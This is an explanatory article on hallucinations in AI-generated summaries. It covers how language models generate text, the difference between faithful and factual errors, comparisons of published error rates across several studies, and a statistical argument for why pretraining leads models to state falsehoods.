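# Hallucination in AI-generated summaries and why it is hard to debug

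## What is a hallucination in a summary?

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model that is false or that the model's source does not support. Language models are programs that predict text, and large ones run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When people ask these systems to summarize a report, contract or meeting transcript, that document is the source. A hallucinated sentence in the summary usually looks like the sentences around it, with the same grammar and confident tone.

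Take an invented source, a four-sentence report of a drug trial:

> For eight weeks, 120 adults with chronic pain took the drug every day. By the end, their average pain score had fallen by 12%. Two participants withdrew. The paper calls for larger trials.

A person could summarise this correctly in one line. A language model usually can too, though it gets there by a rather strange route.

### How a language model writes a summary

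The user pastes the report into a chat window and adds an instruction, such as "Summarise this in a sentence or two." The report and instruction form the prompt, usually preceded by standing instructions from the developer that the user never sees. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Learning", for example, can be one token or two ("learn" and "-ing"). A neural network, which is a very large set of simple calculations, turns the tokens into lists of numbers, processes them layer by layer, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), so each step produces about 128,000 probabilities, nearly all of them tiny.

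The software then picks one token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. For random draws, a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. It adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the calculation again. The loop stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. Many current models generate intermediate reasoning before the answer, using the same loop.

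The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates a single step with the phrase "So long and thanks for". The next word is "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. If the model picks "all", it continues from the longer phrase, and "the" now has probability 0.77. The probability of getting "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

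The same multiplication gives the probability of a whole summary. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_m$ for the tokens of the summary, $y_{<j}$ for the tokens that precede the $j$-th, and $\theta$ for the numbers inside the network. In the notation of Zeng and colleagues,

$$\pi(y \mid x; \theta) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} \pi(y_j \mid x, y_{<j}; \theta).$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt $x$ and everything the model has written so far. No factor measures whether the text is true or agrees with the source. The source affects these probabilities only as part of $x$, by making some continuations more likely than others. A high probability means that a passage is "typical, not correct" (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026).

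Suppose the summary so far is "Pain scores fell by". A good model will put most of the probability on "12", because the report contains that figure. But "21" and "15" are also ordinary ways to continue the phrase, so they get some probability. If the model samples "21", that number becomes part of $y_{<j}$, and every later token depends on both it and the report.

A language model can produce a summary by predicting the next token. *Transformers and Large Language Models*, a piece of teaching material, describes a simple way to do this, which is to add "tl;dr" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") to the end of an article and let the model continue. On the web, "tl;dr" tends to be followed by a short version of the text, so a short version is the likely continuation.

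### What the model brings with it

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. One version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion of them. Developers first set the weights in pretraining, in which the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more probable. This process stores facts in the weights as well as grammar. A network that reliably completes "'A Room of One's Own' was written by" must have stored Virginia Woolf's name in some form.

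Post-training turns the resulting predictor into an assistant. Without it, the model may not answer a request. When someone asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it replied with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Developers first train the model further on many instructions paired with suitable responses, including summaries. They then train it to give responses that people or other models prefer, and to solve problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

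A model's parametric memory is the information its weights absorbed during training. The drug-trial report is only in the prompt. It changes no weights, so the model retains nothing of it after the conversation. A summary can therefore draw on two sources: the text in the prompt and whatever the model retained from the trillions of tokens it was trained on. The finished sentence does not show which source a detail came from.

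A simpler program could avoid much of this by copying sentences from the source. The result, called an extractive summary, cannot turn 12% into 21%, although it can still leave out something important. Chatbots normally write abstractive summaries, which consist of new sentences. A good abstractive summary of the report might be "Pain scores fell by 12% among 120 adults who took the drug for eight weeks, but two withdrew and the authors want larger trials." That sentence is not in the report, but the report supports all of it. New wording is not a hallucination, and neither is a conclusion that follows from the source.

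### Faithful and factual

A statement is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true of the world, and it can be one without the other. Suppose a source says pain scores fell by 12%, but this is a typing error and the real fall was 2%. A summary that gives 12% is faithful but not factual. *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gives an example of the reverse. A document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris". The answer is true, but it is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

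Faithfulness is a more practical test for summaries than factuality. Checking faithfulness requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use, while checking factuality requires an outside authority on what is true. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts this distinction from earlier work. Anyone with the trial report can check a summary against it, but finding out whether pain scores really fell by 12% requires at least the trial's own records.

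Researchers define "hallucination" differently, which affects the scores they publish. Jurafsky and Martin apply the word to factually incorrect text, especially invented people and facts. Bang and colleagues would not apply it to a false statement that a model's training data supported. Two tests based on different definitions can give the same model different scores without either test being wrong.

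An unfaithful statement in a summary is either an intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, or an extrinsic hallucination, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) established these terms for summaries. If an article describes an earthquake in 2020, a summary that dates it to 2015 contains an intrinsic hallucination, and one that adds a flood contains an extrinsic one (*Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them*, 2023).

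Some recent work, including *HalluLens* and *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), has since redefined the second label, "extrinsic," relative to the model's training data instead of the document. This definition makes sense for questions asked without a document, but it is not much use to the reader of a summary, who has the source but has never seen the training data.

### Five faulty summaries of one trial

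Each summary in this table has a different fault. For the third, suppose the drug really has been on sale since 2019.

| Summary | Fault | Faithful? | Factual? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pain scores fell by 21% in a trial of 120 adults." | Changed number | No | No | Intrinsic |
| "In a trial at Northfield General Hospital, pain scores fell by 12%." | Invented hospital | No | No | Extrinsic |
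| "Pain scores fell by 12% in a trial of the drug, which has been on sale since 2019." | True detail, absent from the report | No | Yes | Extrinsic |
| "The drug reduces pain." | Missing limits | No | Unknown | Extrinsic, on most readings |
| "Pain scores fell by 12% in 120 adults after eight weeks." | Misleading omission | Yes, as far as it goes | Yes | Neither, strictly |

The changed number is the easiest to catch, because the report has a figure to compare it with. The hospital is harder to catch because no sentence in the report conflicts with it, so a reader has to read the whole report to confirm that it isn't there. That takes seconds when the report is four sentences long, but much longer when it is two hundred pages.

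People disagree about the sale date. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they are true and improve the summary, and *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also says they could improve one. A patient who wants to know about the drug might be glad to have the date. But a reviewer who has to state accurately what the report contains would be attributing to its authors something they never wrote. The date and the hospital also look alike in the summary, and a reader who has only the report to check against cannot tell that the date is true and the hospital is false.

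"The drug reduces pain" is the one a careful reader is most likely to miss, since every word has some basis in the report. It generalizes from a result in 120 people over eight weeks. It also treats a fall in pain after treatment as an effect of the drug, although the report mentions no comparison group and the pain might have eased anyway. The claim could still be true, but it is unfaithful because this report does not establish it.

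*Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (Onyshchuk, Tarnavskyi and Sumyk, 2026) describes this pattern as common in summaries. The model draws on the right part of the source but goes beyond what the evidence allows. The paper classes such failures as often extrinsic. The 2020 definition of "intrinsic" covered any misuse of the source's own material, not just contradiction, so it would class this sentence as intrinsic. The choice of category matters little as long as someone notices the error.

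The omission is also awkward to classify, in this case because the summary contains no wrong statement. It drops the two withdrawals and the call for larger trials, which makes the result sound settled. If a hallucination has to be a statement, this is not one. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, uses the term more broadly and counts the omission of crucial details as intrinsic hallucination when it leads to an inaccurate picture of the document. The narrow usage is easier to apply, but the omission could still mislead a doctor who relied on the summary when prescribing.

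Critics object to the word "hallucination" because in medicine it means a sensory experience without an external stimulus, and a program that extends a string of tokens has no sensory experiences. Some writers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for filling a gap in memory with invented detail and no intent to deceive, which better fits the hospital in the second summary.

### A defect or a consequence?

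The same loop that produces correct summaries could produce all five of these. When the software outputs "21" instead of "12", no component has failed. The network has calculated its probabilities as usual, and the software has picked a token. Debugging ordinarily means tracing a failure to a faulty line of code and correcting it, so it is unclear what it would mean to debug this system.

Cossio uses a mathematical argument to conclude that hallucination is an innate limitation of these models, not just a bug that better training could remove. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace hallucinations to ordinary statistical error in pretraining. They blame their persistence on tests that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which people could change. They also doubt that word-by-word prediction is the cause, since human speakers produce one word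 at a time too. This leaves open whether a hallucination in a summary is a defect that someone can find and fix or a result of the way the text is produced.

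## How often are AI summaries wrong?

Published error rates for AI summaries produced by systems from 2025 and 2026 range from about 3% to 45%, and much of that spread comes from what the researchers chose to count. A rate of 12% could mean that 12 in 100 summaries contain an error, or that 12 in 100 statements are wrong. In the second case, a long summary will probably contain several errors.

### Summaries of a supplied article

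The most direct test is to give a model an article, ask for a summary and check the summary against the article. Vectara, a company that sells hallucination-detection software, has ranked models this way since 2023. In late 2025 it replaced its original set of 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 harder ones, from fields such as law, medicine, finance and sport. About half are fairly simple texts, like a magazine-style piece on panic attacks, and the rest are dense, like a technical manual on how an electronic device selects its start-up mode. The longest are 32,000 tokens.

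Vectara instructs the model to use only the information in the passage, to infer nothing, and to keep the summary under 20% of the original length. A model that cannot summarise the text is allowed to reply with a fixed sentence saying so. Vectara's own detection program scores each summary from 0 to 1 and counts any below 0.5 as a hallucination. The published rate is the share of summaries counted as hallucinations, excluding articles that the model declined to summarise, so Vectara also publishes how often each model answered.

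At launch, the lowest hallucination rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models. Gemini 3 Pro, a top-of-the-range model that Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4 all exceeded 10%.

Surprisingly, the stronger models did worse, and Vectara doesn't explain why. Models built to reason may draw more conclusions from the text, which this prompt forbids. They may also write longer summaries, which are more likely to fail because the program scores each summary as a whole. Vectara reports average summary lengths but does not adjust the rates for them. Both explanations are guesses, and the ranking shouldn't be taken as a general guide to which model to trust.

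Vectara also found that hallucination rates rise with article length and are consistently higher for complex texts. Errors are therefore likely to be rarer in summaries of short news items than the overall rates suggest, and more common in summaries of technical manuals. The rates are also uncertain because they depend on an automatic detector, and Vectara's *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) acknowledges that such methods still have difficulty identifying hallucinations accurately.

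### Errors per statement and errors per summary

Hospital records are harder to summarize because a patient's record can contain many notes by different people. At the end of August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a preprint about Epic IP Insights, a generative tool built into the electronic records of a seven-hospital health system. The tool produced 706 summaries across 445 patient encounters, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026).

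The researchers built a detector that splits each summary into "atomic content units", roughly its smallest separate claims. They developed it on 30 summaries, checked it against physicians' judgements on five more, and ran it on the remaining 671. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 units in those 671 summaries as hallucinations.

The hospital study's 11.79% isn't directly comparable to Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6% on Vectara's test, because Vectara counts flagged summaries while the hospital study counted flagged units within summaries. The hospital summaries averaged about 60 units each, so 11.79% works out at about seven flagged units per summary. The phrase "twelve percent of time" therefore doesn't mean that one summary in eight contains an error.

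A short calculation connects the two kinds of rate. Suppose each statement has a probability $p$ of being wrong, and errors occur independently of each other. The probability that all $n$ statements in a summary are right is $(1-p)^n$, so

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each statement in a 20-statement summary has a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. The next table applies the formula to other cases.

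| Chance of error per statement | 5 statements | 20 statements | 60 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 12% | 47% | 92% | Over 99.9% |

Errors are unlikely to be independent. A model that has written "21%" instead of "12%" may well base its next sentence on the wrong figure, so some summaries will contain several errors while others have none. For a given error rate, this clustering lowers the share of summaries with at least one error. With 20 statements per summary and a 1% error rate, that share could range from 1%, if every statement in a few summaries were wrong and the rest had no errors, to 20%, if no summary contained more than one error. The average number of errors per summary is 0.2 in every case.

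The same formula can convert a failure rate per summary into an error rate per statement. If Gemini 3 Pro's summaries each contained 20 statements (a number invented for illustration) and errors were independent, its 13.6% failure rate per summary would correspond to an error rate of about 0.7% per statement. The hospital tool's rate would then be about 16 times higher, though it summarized a much messier source and was checked with a different detector.

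The reliability of the 11.79% figure depends on that detector, which agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of 295 units and disagreed on nine. With the same rate of disagreement across all the summaries, the true figure would be about 9% if every disagreement were a false alarm and about 15% if every one were a missed error. Five summaries are a small sample for either estimate. Yesil Science overstates the finding by calling the flagged units "fabricated", since a flagged unit could be a slightly wrong date as well as an invented diagnosis.

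The hallucination rate also doesn't count omissions. On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, but many of the other notes may have been old, repetitive or irrelevant, so the percentage alone doesn't show how much useful information the tool missed. Still, a summary that left out a serious allergy recorded in one of those notes could be dangerous even if it contained no hallucinations.

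The researchers also compared 385 pairs of original and regenerated summaries, and only 37.9% had the same meaning. A doctor who generated a summary a second time could therefore get a different selection of facts. This is not an error rate either, because two different summaries can both be faithful. The clinicians seem to have been cautious. Of those surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification.

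### When a medical inference counts as an error

All of these rates depend on a rule for deciding what the source supports. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026) tested how much the rule matters by scoring the same clinical notes in different ways. They had a language model write a SOAP note for each of 100 anonymised consultation transcripts. A SOAP note is a standard medical format that records the patient's account, the examination findings, the doctor's assessment and the treatment plan.

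A language model then judged every claim in the notes under two sets of instructions. The first counted any claim not directly stated in the conversation as a hallucination, which gave a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. The second allowed paraphrases, equivalent drug names and conclusions that a trained clinician would reasonably draw, and the model could also consult entries from medical reference databases. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

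Some of the literal judge's mistakes are hard to defend. In the paper's worked example, a patient says he has had no vomiting and takes Zestril for his blood pressure. The note records nausea "without emesis" and lists lisinopril, the generic name for Zestril. The judge flagged both as hallucinations, although the model had only changed the wording.

The diagnosis is less clear-cut. The patient describes burning pain after meals and six months of almost daily ibuprofen, which can damage the stomach. The doctor orders a test for the bacterium that causes ulcers but never names a disease, yet the note gives "peptic ulcer disease" as the assessment. Vachhani and colleagues count this as valid inference, and a clinician reading the conversation would probably suspect the same disease. But the note presents as a diagnosis a disease the doctor was still testing for. "Likely peptic ulcer disease,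 awaiting test" would have been safer and closer to the conversation.

Their argument is weakest when the note reports what the doctor did or intends to do. The second judge accepted a plan to consider referral to a specialist if symptoms persisted, on the grounds that guidelines recommend it. The doctor had said nothing about a referral, so the plan is an extrinsic hallucination. The advice may be medically sound, but a colleague who later read the record would believe that the doctor had given it.

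The sample note also gives the patient a "15 pack-year history" of smoking. A pack-year means one pack a day for a year. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years but never said how much. The model seems to have filled in a pack a day, and the result looks like the kind of precise clinical detail a reader would take from a chart.

The averages of 9.1% and 10.4% are close, but the judge and the annotators could have flagged different claims. The second judge also had new instructions and a medical knowledge base, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Even so, the rate fell by almost three quarters without any change to the notes, so published rates of 35% and 9% could describe the same model.

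The hospital study's detector agreed with physicians on nearly every unit in the small validation set, so it was probably not flagging every synonym. It is harder to know whether the detector treated reasonable diagnoses as errors.

### Answers drawn from the news

Many people come across AI summaries when they ask a chatbot about the news and it searches the web for an answer. The chatbot has to find the source as well as report it correctly. The best-known measurement is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. It involved 22 broadcasters from 18 countries.

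In late May and early June 2025, broadcasters put 30 questions that audiences had asked to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Each question came with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and editorialising (adding a slant that the cited source does not contain).

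The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of responses, and an issue of some kind in 81%. The 45% figure is a poor measure of hallucination, though news coverage often quotes it as an error rate. The largest contributor was sourcing, with significant problems in 31% of responses. That category includes both claims that were unfaithful to the cited page and correct answers that came with no source. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, which raised the overall figure.

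Accuracy is closer to what most people mean by "wrong". About 20% of responses had significant accuracy issues, with rates between 18% and 22% for the four assistants. Some of these errors contradicted the source. For example, Gemini wrote that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico applied to certain goods "including fentanyl-related items". According to the White House page it cited, the tariffs punished the two countries for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

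Other answers were faithful to outdated sources. Copilot reported that a bird-flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, based on a 2006 BBC article. A faithfulness test like Vectara's would pass that answer because the article supports it, but the answer would misinform a reader in 2025. In another case, Copilot named Francis as the current pope in late May 2025 and gave the date of his death in the same answer.

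Of the 1,053 responses that contained direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. For example, a BBC article quoted the head of a trade union on "savage pay cuts", but Perplexity changed her words to "drastic pay reductions" and kept the quotation marks. Perplexity also attributed a statement to Birmingham City Council that the BBC could not find.

Assistants had significant issues much more often on harder questions. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found such issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which had kept changing as reports came in, and in 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. A study with more questions like the World Cup one would have found a much lower overall rate for the same assistants.

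The broadcasters are not neutral judges, since they were rating answers about their own journalism and the report calls for regulators to consider action. Some of their complaints also concern subtle distinctions. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE, for example, objected that ChatGPT described a politician as lacking "experience" when the source suggested a lack of "preparation". But readers can check most of the published examples against the articles, and many of the errors are obvious. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, reports that the Polish readership-research organisation PBC repeated the study and got similar results.

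*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, gives a somewhat milder account. The charity put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff annotated the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Many of the answers were reliable and accurate. Recurring faults included giving outdated figures and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. The second fault is easy to miss because the rule itself is real.

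### Comparing the published rates

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| Study | Task | What is counted | Judge | Omissions counted? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Summarise a supplied article | Summaries | Program | No | 3.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite); 13.6% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Hospital preprint, as reported by Yesil Science | Summarise a patient record | Content units | Program | No | 11.79% |
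| Vachhani and colleagues | Write a clinical note from a conversation | Claims | Literal model; inference-aware model; people | No | 35.2%; 9.1%; 10.4% |
| EBU and BBC | Find news sources and answer a question | Responses | Journalists | Yes, under "context" | 20% for accuracy; 45% for any significant issue |

Journalists in the EBU and BBC study judged that 14% of responses had significant problems because they left out information a non-expert would need to understand the answer. The other three rates cover only what the model wrote, so a model can improve its score on them by saying less, even if it leaves out something the reader needs.

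Refusals can similarly distort an error rate, because a model that declines to summarize the hardest documents will look more accurate on the rest. Refusals hardly affected the news study, where the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions, but they could greatly change the rate for a cautious model on Vectara's list.

Someone deciding whether to rely on a summary would benefit most from knowing the error rate per statement for documents like their own, and the number of important omissions. None of these studies provides exactly that, though the hospital study comes closest for its own setting.

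### Are the rates falling?

The best evidence of change comes from the BBC, which ran a first round of its study in December 2024. Among BBC responses, the share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37% by mid-2025, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. Nearly all of the first-round results are now out of date because they describe products that the companies have since changed or replaced.

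The samples were fairly small, with 362 responses in the first round and 237 in the second. If every response is treated as independent, the margin of error is roughly eight percentage points for the overall change and seven for the change in accuracy problems. The overall improvement is therefore probably real, but the fall in accuracy problems could be chance. Much of that fall came from Gemini, whose rate of accuracy problems dropped from 46% to 25%, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. The BBC had also switched from paid to free versions of three of the assistants, which may have hidden some progress.

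Research by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, points the opposite way. The research, cited by the EBU and BBC, tested how chatbots handle false claims in the news. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, and NewsGuard found more false information in their answers. A chatbot that stops refusing may give both more correct answers and more wrong ones, so whether it has improved depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

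Comparing different models on one test avoids some of these problems. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from a test in which the judge is a language model given annotated examples of hallucinations. OpenAI's GPT-4o from November 2024 had a rate of 15.85%, and its successor GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 11.94%. The rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was 6.26%. Newer models tended to do better on this test, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a rate of 16.05%, no better than the older GPT-4o.

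On Vectara's original test, the leading models improved until their scores were so close that the ranking barely distinguished them. When Vectara switched to longer and more complex articles, hallucination rates were much higher again, because the models had become good at a task that was easier than many of the jobs people give them.

Current figures are scarce, even though new models are released often. In July 2026 the EBU was still quoting the 45% result (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026), which was based on answers more than a year old. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o when the broadcasters tested it. Newer models may well do better on the same 30 questions, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had high hallucination rates on Vectara's harder articles, which is a reason not to assume that more capable models write more faithful summaries.

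## Why does learning to predict text lead to false statements?

In pretraining, a model learns to give high probability to text that people have written. Some of that text is false, and models repeat some of its errors, including common misconceptions. But many hallucinations probably don't come from errors in the training data. In May 2025, Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, none in the right season. The model is unlikely to have copied any of these dates from a web page.

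Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give a statistical explanation in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in April 2026 as a revision of their September 2025 preprint. They prove that a model trained only on true text will still state falsehoods about some subjects if its probabilities match the training text in one particular respect.

The proof requires that condition because some models never make false statements. A program that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that copies randomly chosen, error-free training documents. Both are useless for predicting new text. A model that matched the true distribution of text exactly would also make no errors, but it would need an impossibly large amount of training data.

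### Telling valid text from errors

The argument compares writing a text with judging one. Every plausible text that a model might produce belongs either to a set of valid texts, $V$, or to a set of errors, $E$. A text with even one falsehood counts as an error, and "I don't know" counts as valid.

Kalai and colleagues then define a test called "is-it-valid". Half of its items come from the same distribution as the training text, which by assumption contains no errors. The other half are errors, picked uniformly at random from $E$. The task is to label each item as valid or as an error.

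A language model can classify texts as valid or as errors without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every text. The rule labels a text valid if its probability is above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors, and an error otherwise. The threshold is the probability each error would get if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors.

Theorem 1 connects the two tasks:

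$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that the threshold rule mislabels. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model is from meeting the condition on it. Let $T$ be the set of texts above the threshold, $p(T)$ the share of training text in $T$, and $\hat p(T)$ the total probability that the model gives $T$. Then $\delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$.

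Suppose that the only texts are one person's 365 possible birthdays, plus "I don't know". Of these dates, 364 are wrong, so the threshold is 1/364, or about 0.27%. Suppose also that people who write about this person always give the right date, though a particular model may never have seen it. The table applies the theorem to four imaginary models. In the second and third, the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other dates.

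| Model's probabilities | Test items mislabelled | $\delta$ | Lower bound on errors | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all 365 dates | 50% | 0 | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| 99% on the right date | 0% | 0.01 | None | 1% |
| 99% on one wrong date | 50.1% | 0.99 | 0.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% on "I don't know" | 50% | 1 | None | 0% |

The model that gives every date equal probability has learned what a date looks like but nothing about this person. No date reaches the threshold, so the rule labels every date an error and mislabels the valid half of the test. The theorem then guarantees an error rate close to the model's actual error rate.

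The model that favours one wrong date and the model that always abstains both have a large $\delta$, because neither resembles the training text. A large $\delta$ removes almost all of the theorem's guarantee of errors, but it doesn't make a model accurate. The model that favours one date is still nearly always wrong, although the one that abstains never is.

The proof splits the texts at the threshold. Above it, the rule's mistakes are the errors it labels valid. Each of these makes up at most $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, since the errors share half the test equally, but the model generates each one with probability above $1/|E|$. So in this region the model's error rate is at least twice the rule's.

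Below the threshold, the rule's mistakes are valid texts that it labels as errors. Training text makes up half the test, so doubling this part of the misclassification rate gives the share of training text that lies below the threshold. The total probability the model puts there must be within $\delta$ of that share. Little of it can go to valid texts, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each gets at most $1/|E|$, so the rest goes to errors. Adding the bounds for the two regions gives the theorem.

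Chatbots respond to prompts, so the paper also proves a version that includes them. For a prompt $c$, let $V_c$ be the valid responses and $E_c$ the erroneous ones. Theorem 2 is

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta,$$

with the threshold moved to $1/\min_c |E_c|$. The ratio now takes the largest number of valid responses to any prompt and divides it by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. This version assumes that the training text consists of valid dialogues with the same mix of prompts that the model will later receive. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, and expect error rates to be higher when it fails.

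### Why training keeps the calibration term small

The theorem's $\delta$ should be small for pretrained models, because it measures a weak form of miscalibration that pretraining tends to remove. If $\delta$ were large for ordinary models, the theorem would be of little interest.

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. A small $\delta$ requires much less, because the model only has to assign the right total probability to the texts whose individual probabilities it puts above a single threshold. A model that gave every text the same probability would meet this requirement without having learned any language.

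Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log \hat p$ over the training text. Suppose that 60% of the training text lies above the threshold but the model gives those texts only 50% of its probability, so that $\delta$ is 0.1. Multiply all their probabilities by a number $s$ slightly greater than 1, and shrink everything so that the total is still 1. The model now predicts the training text slightly better, and its loss falls. If the model gave those texts too much probability, a value of $s$ slightly below 1 would lower the loss. At $s = 1$, the slope of the loss is exactly $\delta$ in size:

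$$\delta = \left|\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\right|_{s=1}.$$

So as long as $\delta$ isn't zero, an easy adjustment would still improve the network. A network flexible enough to make that adjustment should finish training with a small $\delta$.

Some evidence suggests that real models behave this way. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The measurements come from multiple-choice questions with four answers, so they support the argument only indirectly.

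This derivation does not assume that the training data contain false statements. Removing false statements from the data would stop a model from copying them, but it would not supply a birthday missing from the data.

Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training data helps less than one might expect. The theorem already allows for such examples, since they count as valid text. A model that predicts text learns how often people write "I don't know" in a given situation, which depends on what those people knew. For example, the writer of an obituary knew when the person died, so a model predicting what that writer would have put will produce a date, even if it never saw the obituary.

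### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 3 estimates how many errors to expect for facts that follow no pattern. Each question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others, so learning a thousand birthdays doesn't help a model work out another. The training text either gives the correct answer or gives no answer.

A finished model can't depend on answers that were missing from its training data. The proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* therefore treats these answers as if they were drawn after training. Whatever probabilities the model assigns, the threshold rule will on average be wrong at least half the time on these questions. Doubling that error rate of one half gives one, so the overall error rate is roughly the probability that a question calls for an answer the model never saw.

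Alan Turing devised a method that can estimate this probability, even though it concerns text outside the training data. Suppose a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only one of their species on her list. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird will be a new species is 20%. The reasoning is that a bird picked at random from the 100 can stand in for the next sighting. It is new compared with the other 99 only if it is the sole bird of its species, which is true of 20 birds in 100. Statisticians call the probability he was estimating the "missing mass".

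For a language model, the corresponding figure is the singleton rate, $\text{sr}$. It is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, $N$. Theorem 3 holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta.$$

Each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. The third term accounts for randomness in which examples end up in the training data, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The table uses a singleton rate of 0.20.

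| Training examples | Allowance for chance | Lower bound, before subtracting $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | None |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

With 100 million examples, a calibrated model must get at least about 18% of birthday questions wrong. With 10,000, the theorem's allowance for chance is so large that the minimum error rate it gives is negative. A negative minimum rules nothing out, so it isn't evidence that models with little training data are accurate.

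Kalai and colleagues put the result more simply: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. This is a little loose, because the singleton rate counts examples, not facts. Suppose nine people's birthdays appear once each and Einstein's appears 91 times. Nine of the ten facts are singletons, but they make up only 9 of the 100 examples, so the singleton rate is 9%. The theorem's error rate also weights questions by how common they are, and most questions would be about Einstein.

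The paper shows that no proof could raise the bound by much by describing a calibrated model that memorises every answer in the training data. For any other question, it abstains at the rate expected from the training text and otherwise picks an answer at random. In the birthday case with 100 million examples, its error rate is at most about 20%.

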